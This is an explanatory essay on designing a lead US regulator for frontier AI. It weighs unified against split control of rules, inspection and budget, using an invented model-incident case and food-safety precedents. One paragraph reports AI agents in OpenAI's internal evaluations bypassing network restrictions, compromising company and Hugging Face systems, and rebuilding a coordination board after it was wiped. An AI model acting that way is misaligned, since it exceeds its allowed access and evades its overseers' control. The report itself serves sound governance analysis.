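# The design of a lead AI regulator: who controls policy, inspection and budget, and who speaks during incidents

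## What a lead regulator controls

A lead regulator is the public body with primary responsibility for an area of risk, even where other bodies share the work. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has this role for reactors and the Federal Aviation Administration has it for aircraft, though other agencies are involved in both areas. A lead regulator for artificial intelligence would have primary responsibility for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. A government creating such a body must decide who writes the rules, who inspects the companies, who decides how the money is spent and who informs the public when something goes wrong. One official may hold all these powers, or officials in different agencies may each hold one.

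As of December 2026 the United States has no lead AI regulator. Congress has not passed a federal AI law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills, each of which would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their jurisdictions. The Trump administration's policy framework of March 2026 favoured existing agencies over a new regulator (National Law Review, *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit, tests models, but nobody has a legal duty to act on its findings. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence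 Force, coordinates federal policy. Six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the president, and on 3 December they agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Under the European Union's AI law, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the remaining rules.

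### Rules, inspectors and money

The policy function sets the rules, standards and priorities that regulated firms and inspectors must follow. For frontier AI, this includes deciding which models a rule covers, which dangerous abilities a developer must test for, and how bad a test result must be to keep a model off the market.

Inspection means checking whether firms follow those rules, through visits, tests, audits or access to records and models. An AI inspector mostly needs an account on the system, substantial computing time and permission to try things that ordinary users may not, preferably on the models a company keeps for internal use as well as the ones it sells.

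The two functions overlap, because whoever designs a test also partly decides what the rule means in practice. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), puts shared testing tools in a separate category from both the specifications that define "safe" and the evaluations of particular models. It also notes that frontier assessment is not yet a settled science. An AI inspector will therefore often have to use judgement where a food inspector could look up the answer.

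Line authority is the power to give binding orders to a unit and its staff. Advisers and coordinators have less power. A coordinator can call a meeting and circulate a plan, but cannot make anybody carry it out. The Super Intelligence Force looks like a coordinating body on the evidence so far, since the president's announcement did not specify any authority or oversight duties for it, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes. One of its leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission and can give orders there, but that power comes with his own post and does not extend to the other agencies involved. The *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, says that any AI unit inside the White House could not regulate directly or compel independent commissions to follow its guidance. The Trump administration has since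 contested how independent those commissions are, so the second limit may be weaker than it was in 2023.

Budget authority here means the power to decide how a unit's money and posts are used. (In US budget law, it means the legal permission to commit federal funds.) Someone other than the unit's line manager may hold this power. For example, a department's finance office can freeze hiring in an inspectorate, which reduces inspections much as a direct order would. Congress also holds some of this power. A House draft of June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI over three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But an authorisation only permits a later appropriation, and a sum for the whole unit does not settle who may move money from writing standards to testing models.

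### Unified and split designs

A design is unified if one head below the level of minister or president controls policy, inspection and budget, and split if a different head controls at least one of the three. Without the limit on level, every design would count as unified, because the president heads the whole executive branch.

The chart below shows a split design in an invented department.

```
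Secretary of the department
|
+-- Administrator for AI Safety   (title: head of the AI safety programme)
|     +-- Rules Office            writes standards and guidance
|
+-- Director of Field Operations
|     +-- AI Inspectorate         tests models, visits developers
|     +-- Other inspectorates
|
+-- Chief Financial Officer
      +-- Budget Office           allots money and posts to every unit
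```

The Administrator's title covers the programme, and journalists call her about it, but she controls only part of it. She can order the Rules Office to redraft a standard. To send inspectors to a developer, she must ask the Director of Field Operations, who has other inspectorates to staff and may refuse. Even if he agrees, the Budget Office may have committed the computing money elsewhere. If either office blocks her, she can only take the matter to the Secretary, who has the rest of the department to run.

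The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to appoint a new head of its food programme. Three of the agency's former food safety chiefs objected that this person would have no direct authority over the field units that ran inspections and used about two-thirds of the food budget, according to Food Safety News' *Former FDA officials tell congressional committee that agency needs uninterrupted chain* (2023).

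To unify the design, the Secretary would have to move the AI Inspectorate under the Administrator and give her control of its money and posts. Either change alone would leave the design split. If the Administrator had the inspectors but not the money, she could order an inspection but might not be able to pay for it. Control of the money alone would let her withhold funds from an inspection but not start one.

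A single function can also be split between agencies. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts that an executive order in June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for assessing frontier models. Three bodies then shared responsibility for part of the inspection function before anyone had decided who would write binding rules.

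### Accountability

Accountability here means that a decision is made by an identifiable person whom others can question, overrule and remove. A congressional committee must know whom to summon, a superior or a court must be able to reverse the decision, and the person who made it must have something to lose if it was a bad one. The need for an identifiable person is practical. PBS's *Panel calls for stronger leadership, clearer mission of FDA foods program* reports that the panel reviewing the FDA's food programme blamed "constant turmoil" there partly on the "lack of a single, clearly identified person" in charge.

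The words "for a decision" exclude some actions that resemble accountability. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* partly attributes the removal to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. The removal leaves little doubt that the White House controlled the post, but it is hard to see it as holding Burns to account for a decision he had made.

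By this definition, the Administrator on the chart is accountable for the wording of her standards but not for a late inspection, because the inspectors do not report to her. Congress would probably still summon her about the delay. The Director of Field Operations is accountable for it, though people outside the department may not know to ask him. Only the Secretary is accountable for the programme as a whole.

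A unified design does not guarantee accountability either. A single head would control the rules, the inspectors and the money. If she had a fixed term and no superior or court could reverse her decisions, Congress could only ask her questions.

### An invented case: Calder 3

A developer called Calder releases a model, Calder 3, after its own tests find no serious danger. Three weeks later a university laboratory connects the model to a free security-scanning tool and finds that it can break into the software that controls pumps at municipal water plants, succeeding in 7 of 20 attempts against a replica. Nobody knows of a real attack. Thousands of businesses already use the model.

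The current rule bars the release of any model that can attack critical infrastructure without expert help. Calder's lawyers argue that the scanning tool counts as expert help. The university's researchers answer that anyone can download the tool in a minute.

Someone now has to make five decisions.

| Decision | What makes it difficult | Who holds it on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Did Calder break the rule? | The rule does not define "expert help" | Administrator for AI Safety |
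| Should inspectors go in? | They would have to leave another developer's inspection unfinished | Director of Field Operations |
| Where does the money come from? | Six weeks of testing costs $2 million, and this year's computing budget is gone | Chief Financial Officer |
| Must Calder correct the model? | A filter might not work, and withdrawal would cut off the businesses that rely on it | Unclear |
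| What should the public hear, and from whom? | Details could help an attacker, and silence leaves the water plants exposed | Unclear |

The power to order a correction does not clearly fall under policy, inspection or budget, and drafters have assigned it differently. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under a draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to lawmakers, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In the invented department, the power presumably belongs to the Secretary, because nobody lower can bind both the rule-writers and the inspectors.

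The decisions also depend on each other. The Administrator cannot be confident that Calder broke the rule until inspectors have repeated the university's test. The Director may be unwilling to pull inspectors off another job until the Administrator tells him a breach is likely. The Chief Financial Officer wants a written request from both of them. This could waste a week while the model stays on sale. But it also prevents any single official from sending inspectors into Calder on a hunch or to please a rival, and a company in Calder's position would value that protection.

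### Report, investigation and public statement

Learning of an incident, investigating it and speaking about it call for different powers, and different authorities can carry out each task. News coverage tends to treat those authorities as a single body.

An incident report is a notice from a firm to an authority, confidential or public, that a serious failure has happened. Whether Calder must file one depends on the wording of the law, because the model has not harmed anybody yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June House draft did not require actual harm before an event counted as a "critical safety incident", whereas the state laws in California and New York generally do. The university's finding might therefore be reportable under the federal draft but not under the state laws. It is also not obvious where in the US government a report should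 go. The Super Intelligence Force is to review how agencies learn of AI breaches and failures, and it has 120 days from its creation in October to report to the president, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

A regulator can receive reports with little more than a mailbox and someone to read them. To establish what happened and why, it needs inspectors and access to the model, and access currently depends largely on the company. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers usually grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Under those terms, an investigator could examine only as much of Calder 3 as Calder allowed, and might have signed away the right to describe what she found.

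A public statement is what an authority or firm tells the public about the incident. It can be truthful and still leave out much of the report, which may contain trade secrets or a usable method of attack. Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding in advance who receives what, with unclassified ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for officials with clearance. An authority may also lack the power to publish what it knows. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from releasing its model assessments, although the testing continued.

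The timing would also differ in the Calder case. The company could file a report within a day or two, but the inspectors would need their six weeks. The water plant managers would want information on the first evening, when the department could truthfully tell them only that a university had broken into a replica in seven of twenty attempts and that nobody had yet checked the result.

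## The case for one authority over policy, inspection and budget

The week that the invented department could lose over Calder 3 is the kind of waste that supporters of a unified design want to prevent. Their argument has four premises:

- A regulator's priorities take effect only if its inspectors and its money follow them.
- Congress can hold one head to account more easily than several officials who share a decision.
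- Decisions in a crisis cannot wait for several offices to agree.
- Few people can evaluate frontier models, and a government wastes them if it scatters them across agencies.

If all this is true, one head should control policy, inspection and budget. But some of the premises, taken alone, support something weaker.

### Priorities, inspectors and money

The Administrator on the chart could declare attacks on water systems her top priority while the inspectors kept testing for something else. The former FDA officials worried about the same problem in the food programme.

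Governments have tended to build the capacity to test AI models without the power to act on the results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogued the rules and public bodies of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Eleven have created a body to evaluate AI models, but only one of these bodies, the EU's AI Office, can act on its findings. Of the 31 public bodies set up specifically for AI across all twenty jurisdictions, four have enforcement powers, and one of those four is only proposed in a Kenyan bill. Schwab and colleagues also cite an assessment that the AI Office has too few resources for its mandate, which may leave companies to lead the implementation of its code of practice.

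Governments could close this gap without merging anything. A law could require an existing regulator to respond to an evaluation institute's findings within, say, ten days, and Schwab and colleagues treat the gap as a matter of mandate. The institute would still choose what to look for, however, and a rule-writer who suspects that new models can attack water plants needs someone to test for that now. This argument for a single authority seems right, but the survey cannot show that unified regulators do better, because it records legal powers rather than results and only nine of its 144 public bodies are dedicated AI regulators.

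### One person who answers

In a 1941 dispute with Carl Friedrich, the political scientist Herman Finer argued that democratic government depends on clear lines of command. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* recounts the dispute. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a related demand that every consequential decision about frontier AI have an identifiable owner. The demand is mainly for the laboratories, but also for regulators.

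A split design also makes each official responsible for some decisions. A single head helps most with failures that are no one official's responsibility. For example, if the inspection of Calder starts late because three offices were waiting for each other, each can truthfully blame the other two.

But a head who answers for everything may protect herself first. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients, and an AI regulator could similarly refuse every difficult model. They propose judging the decision rather than the outcome. A reviewer would ask whether the official disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. The official could then use that record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

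That remedy needs a reviewer who does not work for her. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on an independent outside check for the same reason. Their argument therefore supports giving each decision one owner, but not creating a regulator that nobody else can overrule.

### Speed in a crisis

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, and that the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. If officials had needed two weeks to agree on an order, it could easily have been out of date by the time they issued it.

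The same incident also counts against the premise. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. This delay of about two months occurred within a single company, and it is not obvious that a shorter chain of command would have helped.

Speed does not always require a single head either, because an organisation can stop quickly without waiting for its chief. Stock exchanges halt trading at levels fixed in advance, so nobody has to decide during a panic. In a rocket launch, any one station can hold the countdown with a "no-go". Rosenbacke and colleagues use both examples.

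A supporter of unity can answer the stock exchange example fairly easily. A price is a number, but somebody would have to interpret "expert help" before an automatic stop could apply to Calder 3. The rocket launch is harder to answer because it suggests that a government could let several officials halt a model while requiring one official's approval to restart it. The premise therefore supports a single head for decisions that need judgement and coordination, but not necessarily for an emergency stop.

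### Scarce evaluators

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue for pooling expertise in British policing, where individual forces mostly cannot scrutinise what AI vendors tell them. They think the skill to evaluate general-purpose AI in real use is too rare for dozens of forces and advisory boards each to acquire it. They want one independent body to have both the experts and regulatory authority. It would decide which uses may go ahead, and it could suspend an authorisation when a developer changes the model, because approval of one version is not reliable evidence about the next.

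A shared laboratory could pool experts for several regulators without giving those experts power. But giving them power may help governments recruit them. Governments rarely match industry salaries, and the chance to make real decisions is one of the few things they can offer instead.

The more serious difficulty, which Relins and Birks raise themselves, is that a body with most of the experts may become the only one able to check its own evaluations. They propose that it publish its methods, findings and reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to scrutinise them. That is a good answer for software that summarises police reports, but a weaker one for Calder 3, because a full account of the method would also explain how to attack a water plant. A frontier regulator would need a few outside reviewers with security clearance, and they would have to come from the same small pool of experts.

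### Supervision: information joined to discretion

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Peter Wills for the research organisation GovAI, gives the most developed argument for keeping inspectors close to decisions. Wills uses "supervision" to mean giving public servants broad access to information about a firm and discretion to act on what they learn. His model is banking, where a supervisor can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at any level and examine a new product before it goes on sale. If something looks wrong, the supervisor can give informal advice, require a change or begin formal enforcement.

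For AI, a law would first forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would then collect regular reports on safety measures and test results, ask for more when something worried them, and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practices among developers. If serious risks appeared, they could delay a release, require modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also learn about unannounced models that a company uses internally, which a regulator that waits for product launches would miss.

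Wills thinks this suits AI because nobody yet knows which detailed rules would work. The government could build expertise now and tighten its oversight later. Discretion also gives firms a reason to cooperate, since a company that volunteers information can expect lighter oversight.

Supervision that rewards candour works better when one body, preferably one team, both inspects firms and decides on enforcement. The official who rewards candour must know which firms have been candid, and firms must believe that the people questioning them can influence what happens next. An inspector who can only forward a report to another agency has little to offer firms or threaten them with.

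Some evidence from finance also supports giving one authority control of both policy and inspection. Schwab and colleagues surveyed 101 instruments, and five financial documents supplied 15 of the 55 provisions they classed as enforceable guidance. Financial regulators already supervise the firms to which they issue guidance, so a firm that ignores it can expect questions at its next supervisory meeting. The count is partly circular, because the researchers classed a recommendation as enforceable when its issuer had enforcement powers. Their account of the United Arab Emirates is more persuasive. A bank there risks its licence if it ignores central bank guidance on AI, although the guidance is not formally binding.

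This argument does not show that a country needs only one supervisor. The United States has several for its banks, including the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and each combines information with discretion. The argument also has little bearing on who should write general rules or control the budget.

Wills warns that supervisors may treat firms arbitrarily, become too deferential to them (a form of capture) or obstruct useful innovation. Companies may not know how to comply. Access to company secrets makes the supervisor a target for hackers, and its remit may expand into matters that other regulators handle better. In the abstract of his full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he limits supervision to cases where no other approach can achieve the regulator's objective, the objective outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion,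 and supervision could succeed. He believes frontier AI meets this test. Someone who thinks fixed rules or liability could achieve the objective would reject the model on the first condition.

### Proposals for a single body

One of the more ambitious plans, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* by the campaign group ControlAI, would turn the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, into an independent agency outside the Commerce Department. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues count would put their regulators inside the department.

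The agency would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and data centres would need another if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need a third, which would specify the application's purpose. The agency would also set safety standards and enforce bans on certain capabilities, including the ability of AI systems to improve other AI systems. An expert board would define the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. Fees from regulated companies could fund the agency.

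ControlAI's plan would give one body a great deal of power, but would put a commission in charge rather than one person. Commissioners would serve staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. They would decide by vote, which is slower than leaving decisions to a single director, and Congress would find it harder to hold any one of them responsible. The plan also leaves open how the commission would relate to the board that can order a shutdown. ControlAI is tentative about where to put the commission, too. In a footnote, it accepts that Congress might keep the body in Commerce, move it to another department or create a coordinating committee instead, though most of the arguments for a single authority would not apply to a committee.

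A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes further by proposing a cabinet-level AI agency. The Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* also describes a pause on advanced development until that agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Cabinet rank alone would not unify the design, because the rule-writers and inspectors could still have separate chiefs.

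Academics and advocates were calling for a single digital regulator before most politicians worried about frontier AI. On 25 February 2026, George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator brought many of them together. The organisers count more than 20 proposals and analyses of them on their page, *Designing a New Digital Regulator* (Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics, 2026). Lenhart and Ramzanali summarise each one in *Annotated Bibliography* (2026).

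Most of these proposals combine subjects, such as competition and privacy, rather than functions, such as policy and inspection. In 2019 the Stigler Committee, a group of more than 30 academics and other experts, called for a "single powerful regulator" of digital platforms. The regulator would impose open standards, make companies let users move their data, and monitor manipulative design. Mark MacCarthy's 2023 book proposes one agency to balance competition, privacy and free speech, because they can conflict. Harold Feld and Lisa Macpherson of the advocacy group Public Knowledge would put platforms and AI tools under the same commission. They concede that a new agency is difficult to create but still prefer it to expanding an existing one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025). An agency could cover all these subjects and still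 have inspectors who do not answer to its rule-writers.

A few proposals in the bibliography address a regulator's functions. Andrew Tutt's "FDA for Algorithms" (2016) would sort algorithms by their potential for harm, keep them off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective, and restrict their use afterwards. Asad Ramzanali's 2021 thesis recommends a privacy agency, led by one director, that could make rules, supervise firms and enforce the law. Ganesh Sitaraman would replace the Federal Trade Commission's panel with a single director.

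*A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) still lists the choice between a commission and a single director as an open question after the summit, along with funding, capture, licensing and overlap with existing agencies. Lenhart and Ramzanali did not ask the summit's participants to endorse anything.

Critics question the motives behind the proposals as well as their design. Spiwak (2026), in *A poor case for a "digital platform agency"*, attributes them to frustration with antitrust cases, which are slow and demand a lot of evidence. When OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* warned that licences tend to protect the companies that already hold them.

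### Landau's case for overlap

Martin Landau, a political scientist, attacked the assumption behind all the premises disputed so far, that duplication in government is waste. His 1969 article in *Public Administration Review* opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder, because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau wrote that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argued that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors.

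This argument can be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency misses one dangerous model in five. If a second agency misses just as many, but independently of the first, both will miss only one in 25. Adding the second agency would then cut missed models by four-fifths, which few reforms inside a single agency could do.

The calculation assumes that the two agencies' misses are independent, though, and those of two AI regulators might not be. If both relied on Calder's own tests, they would tend to miss the same things. Each might also work less hard because it expected the other to catch any problem. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier work for treating agencies' behaviour as fixed, and built a model in which agencies choose their own policies or levels of effort. If reduced effort raised each agency's miss rate from 20 to 45 per cent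 in the invented example, together they would miss about 20 per cent of dangerous models, no better than one diligent agency.

Defenders of a single authority can also reply with Landau's own story, in which the aircraft had spare ways to steer but one pilot chose among them. A government could likewise pay for several independent tests of a model and leave the decision to one official. This would keep most of the benefit of redundancy in finding errors, but it would not protect anyone if the official saw the results and made the wrong decision.

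Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, complained that proverbs usually come in contradictory pairs, so people can always find one to justify what they have already decided. "Put one person in charge" and "never rely on one person" are such a pair. Which one to follow depends on whether, in a given case, it is more likely that nobody acts in time or that the person in charge acts wrongly. Landau's argument seems stronger than the case for unity when the task is finding dangers, but weaker when it is sending out inspectors and paying for them, because a second office with a veto adds delay without adding another test.

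### Calder 3 under one head

Suppose the Secretary has moved the AI Inspectorate and its budget under the Administrator. The Administrator receives the university's finding on a Monday morning. By that afternoon she has told her Rules Office to draft an interpretation of "expert help" and pulled four inspectors off the other developer's case. She takes the $2 million for testing from a project on future standards, assuming her appropriation from Congress allows the transfer. The inspectors start on Tuesday, about a week earlier than they might have under the split design.

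The full tests still take six weeks, but the inspectors could repeat the university's 20 attempts in the first few days. A similar result would give her some evidence of her own. She still could not order Calder to correct the model unless Congress had given her that power. With the discretion that Wills recommends, she could require a temporary filter while testing continued, and escalate if the filter failed.

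Calder's lawyers would notice that the same person had written the rule, decided what it meant, chosen the investigators and judged their evidence. If her reading of "expert help" was wrong, her own staff might hesitate to say so. The other developer's inspection would also be half finished, and only the Secretary could overrule her choice.

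## The case for separating the functions

Advocates of separation share the objection of Calder's lawyers, but they want three different things, and a government can adopt any one without the others:

- One body assesses a risk and another decides what to do about it. Otherwise scientists may shade their findings to suit a policy that their chief has already announced.
- The body that regulates an industry does not also promote it. Otherwise officials must weigh public safety against sales they are supposed to increase.
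- Outsiders investigate serious failures. If the rules were at fault, a regulator that investigates itself has a reason to blame the company instead.

Only separating assessment from decision conflicts with a unified design. For frontier AI, assessing a model and inspecting it are largely the same work, so an independent assessor would take much of the inspection away from the rule-writer. But a unified regulator could easily sit outside the department that promotes the industry it regulates, and outsiders could investigate its failures.

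### BSE and the agriculture ministry

All three ideas shaped the response to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. British vets identified this fatal brain disease in 1986. It spread through cattle feed made from the remains of other cattle. For years, ministers assured the public that beef was safe. Then, on 20 March 1996, they announced that people had probably caught a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease from BSE. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

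The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) sponsored the farming and food industries and was also responsible for much of food safety. In March 1997 the Labour Party, then in opposition, asked the nutrition scientist Philip James to design a new agency. The University of Reading's *Proposed UK Food Standards Agency* reproduces the summary of his proposal. James criticised the existing system for secrecy, a conflict between public and vested interests, and fragmentation, with the health department leading on hygiene, MAFF leading on chemical safety and labelling, and local authorities enforcing most of the law.

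James proposed taking food safety away from the promoters of farming and giving nearly all of the work to one agency. It would make policy, assess the science, monitor the food supply and hold enforcement powers. In principle, all public money for food safety would pass through it. Supporters of a single authority can therefore cite James in support.

The new Labour government accepted most of this in a white paper, the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food's *The Food Standards Agency* (1998). Local authorities would keep their inspectors, but the agency would set standards for them and could step in if they failed. It would answer to Parliament through health ministers, and it could publish any advice it gave them. Ministers who rejected the advice would have to explain why to Parliament and the public. Ministers could give the agency directions if it acted outside its legal principles,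 but could not use that power to stop an unpopular recommendation.

The *Food Standards Act 1999* made protecting public health the main objective of the Food Standards Agency, and came fully into force in April 2000. The Act also lets the agency publish its advice, with limited exceptions, even where other laws would prohibit it. Today the agency advises ministers on policy, inspects meat, wine and dairy producers, and gathers the scientific evidence for its own decisions.

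A later government can reverse such a separation, at least partly. According to the Health Foundation, ministers moved nutrition policy in England to the health department and some labelling policy to MAFF's successor in 2010. New Zealand took its food safety authority out of the agriculture ministry in 2007 and put it back three years later.

### What the BSE Inquiry found

The government set up the BSE Inquiry on 12 January 1998, the same month as the white paper, to review how the disease emerged and how officials responded. The inquiry reported in October 2000, after the new agency had opened, so Britain redesigned its food regulation without waiting for the official account of what went wrong.

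That account did not entirely support the redesign. The inquiry concluded that MAFF had not made a policy of favouring farmers over consumers. It criticised slow bureaucracy, poor enforcement of sensible measures, and a government campaign of reassurance driven by fear of public over-reaction. The dual role may still have mattered, because a ministry that sponsors beef farmers has more reason than most to fear alarm about beef. But James had written only that the public perceived industrial interests as deciding food safety questions, and one of his main aims was to restore confidence within three years. The BSE record is good evidence that a dual role destroys trust, but weaker evidence that it caused the disaster.

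This is a problem for the three bills in Congress that would put an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, because the department also promotes American business. CAISI already describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and not as an independent evaluator, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. An official who found Calder 3 dangerous would report to a Secretary who also wants American models to sell abroad. Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the regulator a fixed-term head and the right to publish, but moving it to another department, as Britain did, would be simpler.

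The inquiry also supports the case for independent investigation. It could conclude that ministers had reassured the public too much, which few MAFF officials could have written about their own ministers. A regulator that investigates a failure can usually conclude either that a company broke a good rule or that the rule was bad, and the second conclusion damages the regulator's own reputation.

Still, outside investigation was slow. The government took 21 months after the announcement of March 1996 to decide to hold an inquiry, and the inquiry itself took more than two and a half years. By the time of the decision, a different party was in power and had little to lose from criticism of its predecessors. A permanent investigator, which aviation has, does not depend on a change of government. For frontier AI, such an investigator would need a guaranteed right of access to logs and models.

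### Europe's separate assessor

The European Union went further than Britain by separating the scientists from the decision-makers. Committees that formally assisted the European Commission had previously been in charge, in fact, of both assessing food risks and regulating them, according to *Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Regulation*. *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks and left the decisions to the Commission and the other lawmakers. A Commission text on EU Monitor calls this separation the law's "single biggest innovation".

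The regulation defines a risk by how likely a harmful effect is and how severe it would be. Risk assessment has four steps, which translate fairly well to Calder 3:

1. Identify the hazard. The model can break into the software that controls water pumps.
2. Characterise it. How often does it succeed, and what could an attacker then do to the water?
3. Assess exposure. How many plants run that software, and how many people could get hold of the model and the scanning tool?
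4. Characterise the risk, by combining the answers into an estimate of likelihood and severity.

Risk management means deciding what to do about the result. Here officials may also weigh "other legitimate factors", which for food include economic effects, ethics and whether a control is feasible. Deciding whether to cut off the thousands of businesses that use Calder 3 would be risk management.

Several rules protect the assessors. Independent scientists sit on EFSA's panels. Commission officials may attend the meetings but may not try to influence the discussion. EFSA can start an assessment without a request. It must publish its opinions, including minority views, and it may never keep its conclusions about foreseeable health effects confidential.

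EFSA's funding arrangements protect its independence less well. EFSA's *Annual Accounts 2025* (2026) explains that the agency operates separately from the Commission but depends on the general EU budget. Under the 2002 regulation, EFSA's management board prepares a spending estimate and the Commission then puts a figure into the draft EU budget, so the decision-maker has some influence over the assessor's income. Inspection is also largely separate, because national governments carry out most of it.

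Germany shows that a country can separate assessment from management without separating promotion from regulation. After the BSE crisis, it created a federal institute to assess food risks and a separate office to manage them, and both are now under the agriculture ministry.

### Criticism of the split

Most complaints about EFSA concern delay. FoodNavigator's *EFSA wants to get 'faster and smarter'* (2025) reports that food companies say slow assessments put them at a "competitive disadvantage", and that the agency accepts it must work faster. EFSA's executive director listed speed as a priority for 2026 in *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (Kriz, 2026). *Update on Speed of Risk Assessment* (de Sèze and Vagenende, 2026), presented to EFSA's board, shows that the agency has also begun to measure the total time an assessment takes, including "clockstops", the pauses while an applicant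 supplies more data. Without such measures, an assessor could meet all its legal deadlines while applicants waited for years.

It is hard to say how much of the delay comes from the separation, because a unified agency would have to read the same studies and ask for the same missing data.

Another complaint is that scientists who work separately from decision-makers may answer a question nobody needs answered. In a letter published by Euroseeds (2025), industry groups asked the Commission to take a more active part in guiding risk evaluation and putting it in context. The groups have an obvious interest in friendlier assessments, but the preamble to the 2002 regulation recognises the same problem and says the link between assessors and managers should be stronger. A decision-maker can reasonably tell the assessor which question matters, provided she has no say in the answer.

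A deeper objection is that assessment already contains policy. MAFF conceded in its white paper that some political judgement is inevitable when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose the assessors of Calder 3 must decide whether to assume an attacker with a computing degree or a bored teenager. The choice could change the estimated risk a great deal, and no experiment can settle which attacker the law should guard against. If they choose without saying so, unelected scientists have made policy, and the official who signs the decision can say she merely followed the science.

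This objection seems correct, but it is a better argument for publishing the assumptions than for merging the bodies. An assessor could report a result for each attacker and leave the choice to the decision-maker. A single agency would make the same hidden choices, and outsiders might find them harder to see.

The European Commission has been evaluating EFSA's work from 2017 to 2024. *EFSA's biological hazards work backed in survey* (Food Safety News, 2025) reports that the public consultation drew 188 responses, most of them from respondents who had dealt with EFSA directly. They rated the agency's expertise highest on biological hazards and contaminants. Their answers suggest that its scientists have earned some respect, though a survey cannot show whether food is safer than it would have been under one agency.

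### Specifications, tools and evaluations

In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an AI standards body modelled on the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Nguyen and colleagues accept that such a body could work, but they want to divide its tasks and its money from the start.

Some proponents of separation worry mainly about repeating what happened with credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which damaged public trust in the ratings. These proponents argue that a majority of public members on the board does not fully solve the problem, because those members' interests can shift over time. They would therefore keep industry money away from particular tasks.

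| Task | Who would do it | Who would pay | Conflict it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications, which define "safe" and "tested" | Not specified | Only sources outside the industry | Companies paying for the rules that bind them |
| Infrastructure, meaning shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons | AI companies | Each company testing with tools that suit its own model |
| Evaluation of particular models | Institutions with a record of serving the public interest | Not stated outright | Companies choosing their own examiners |

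For evaluation, Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing a body such as RAND, which has long experience of classified defence research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. A small group of intelligence officials could tell the evaluators about threats but would not write the tests. Staff would also face conflict-of-interest rules meant to stop them from using the work to get jobs at the companies they examined.

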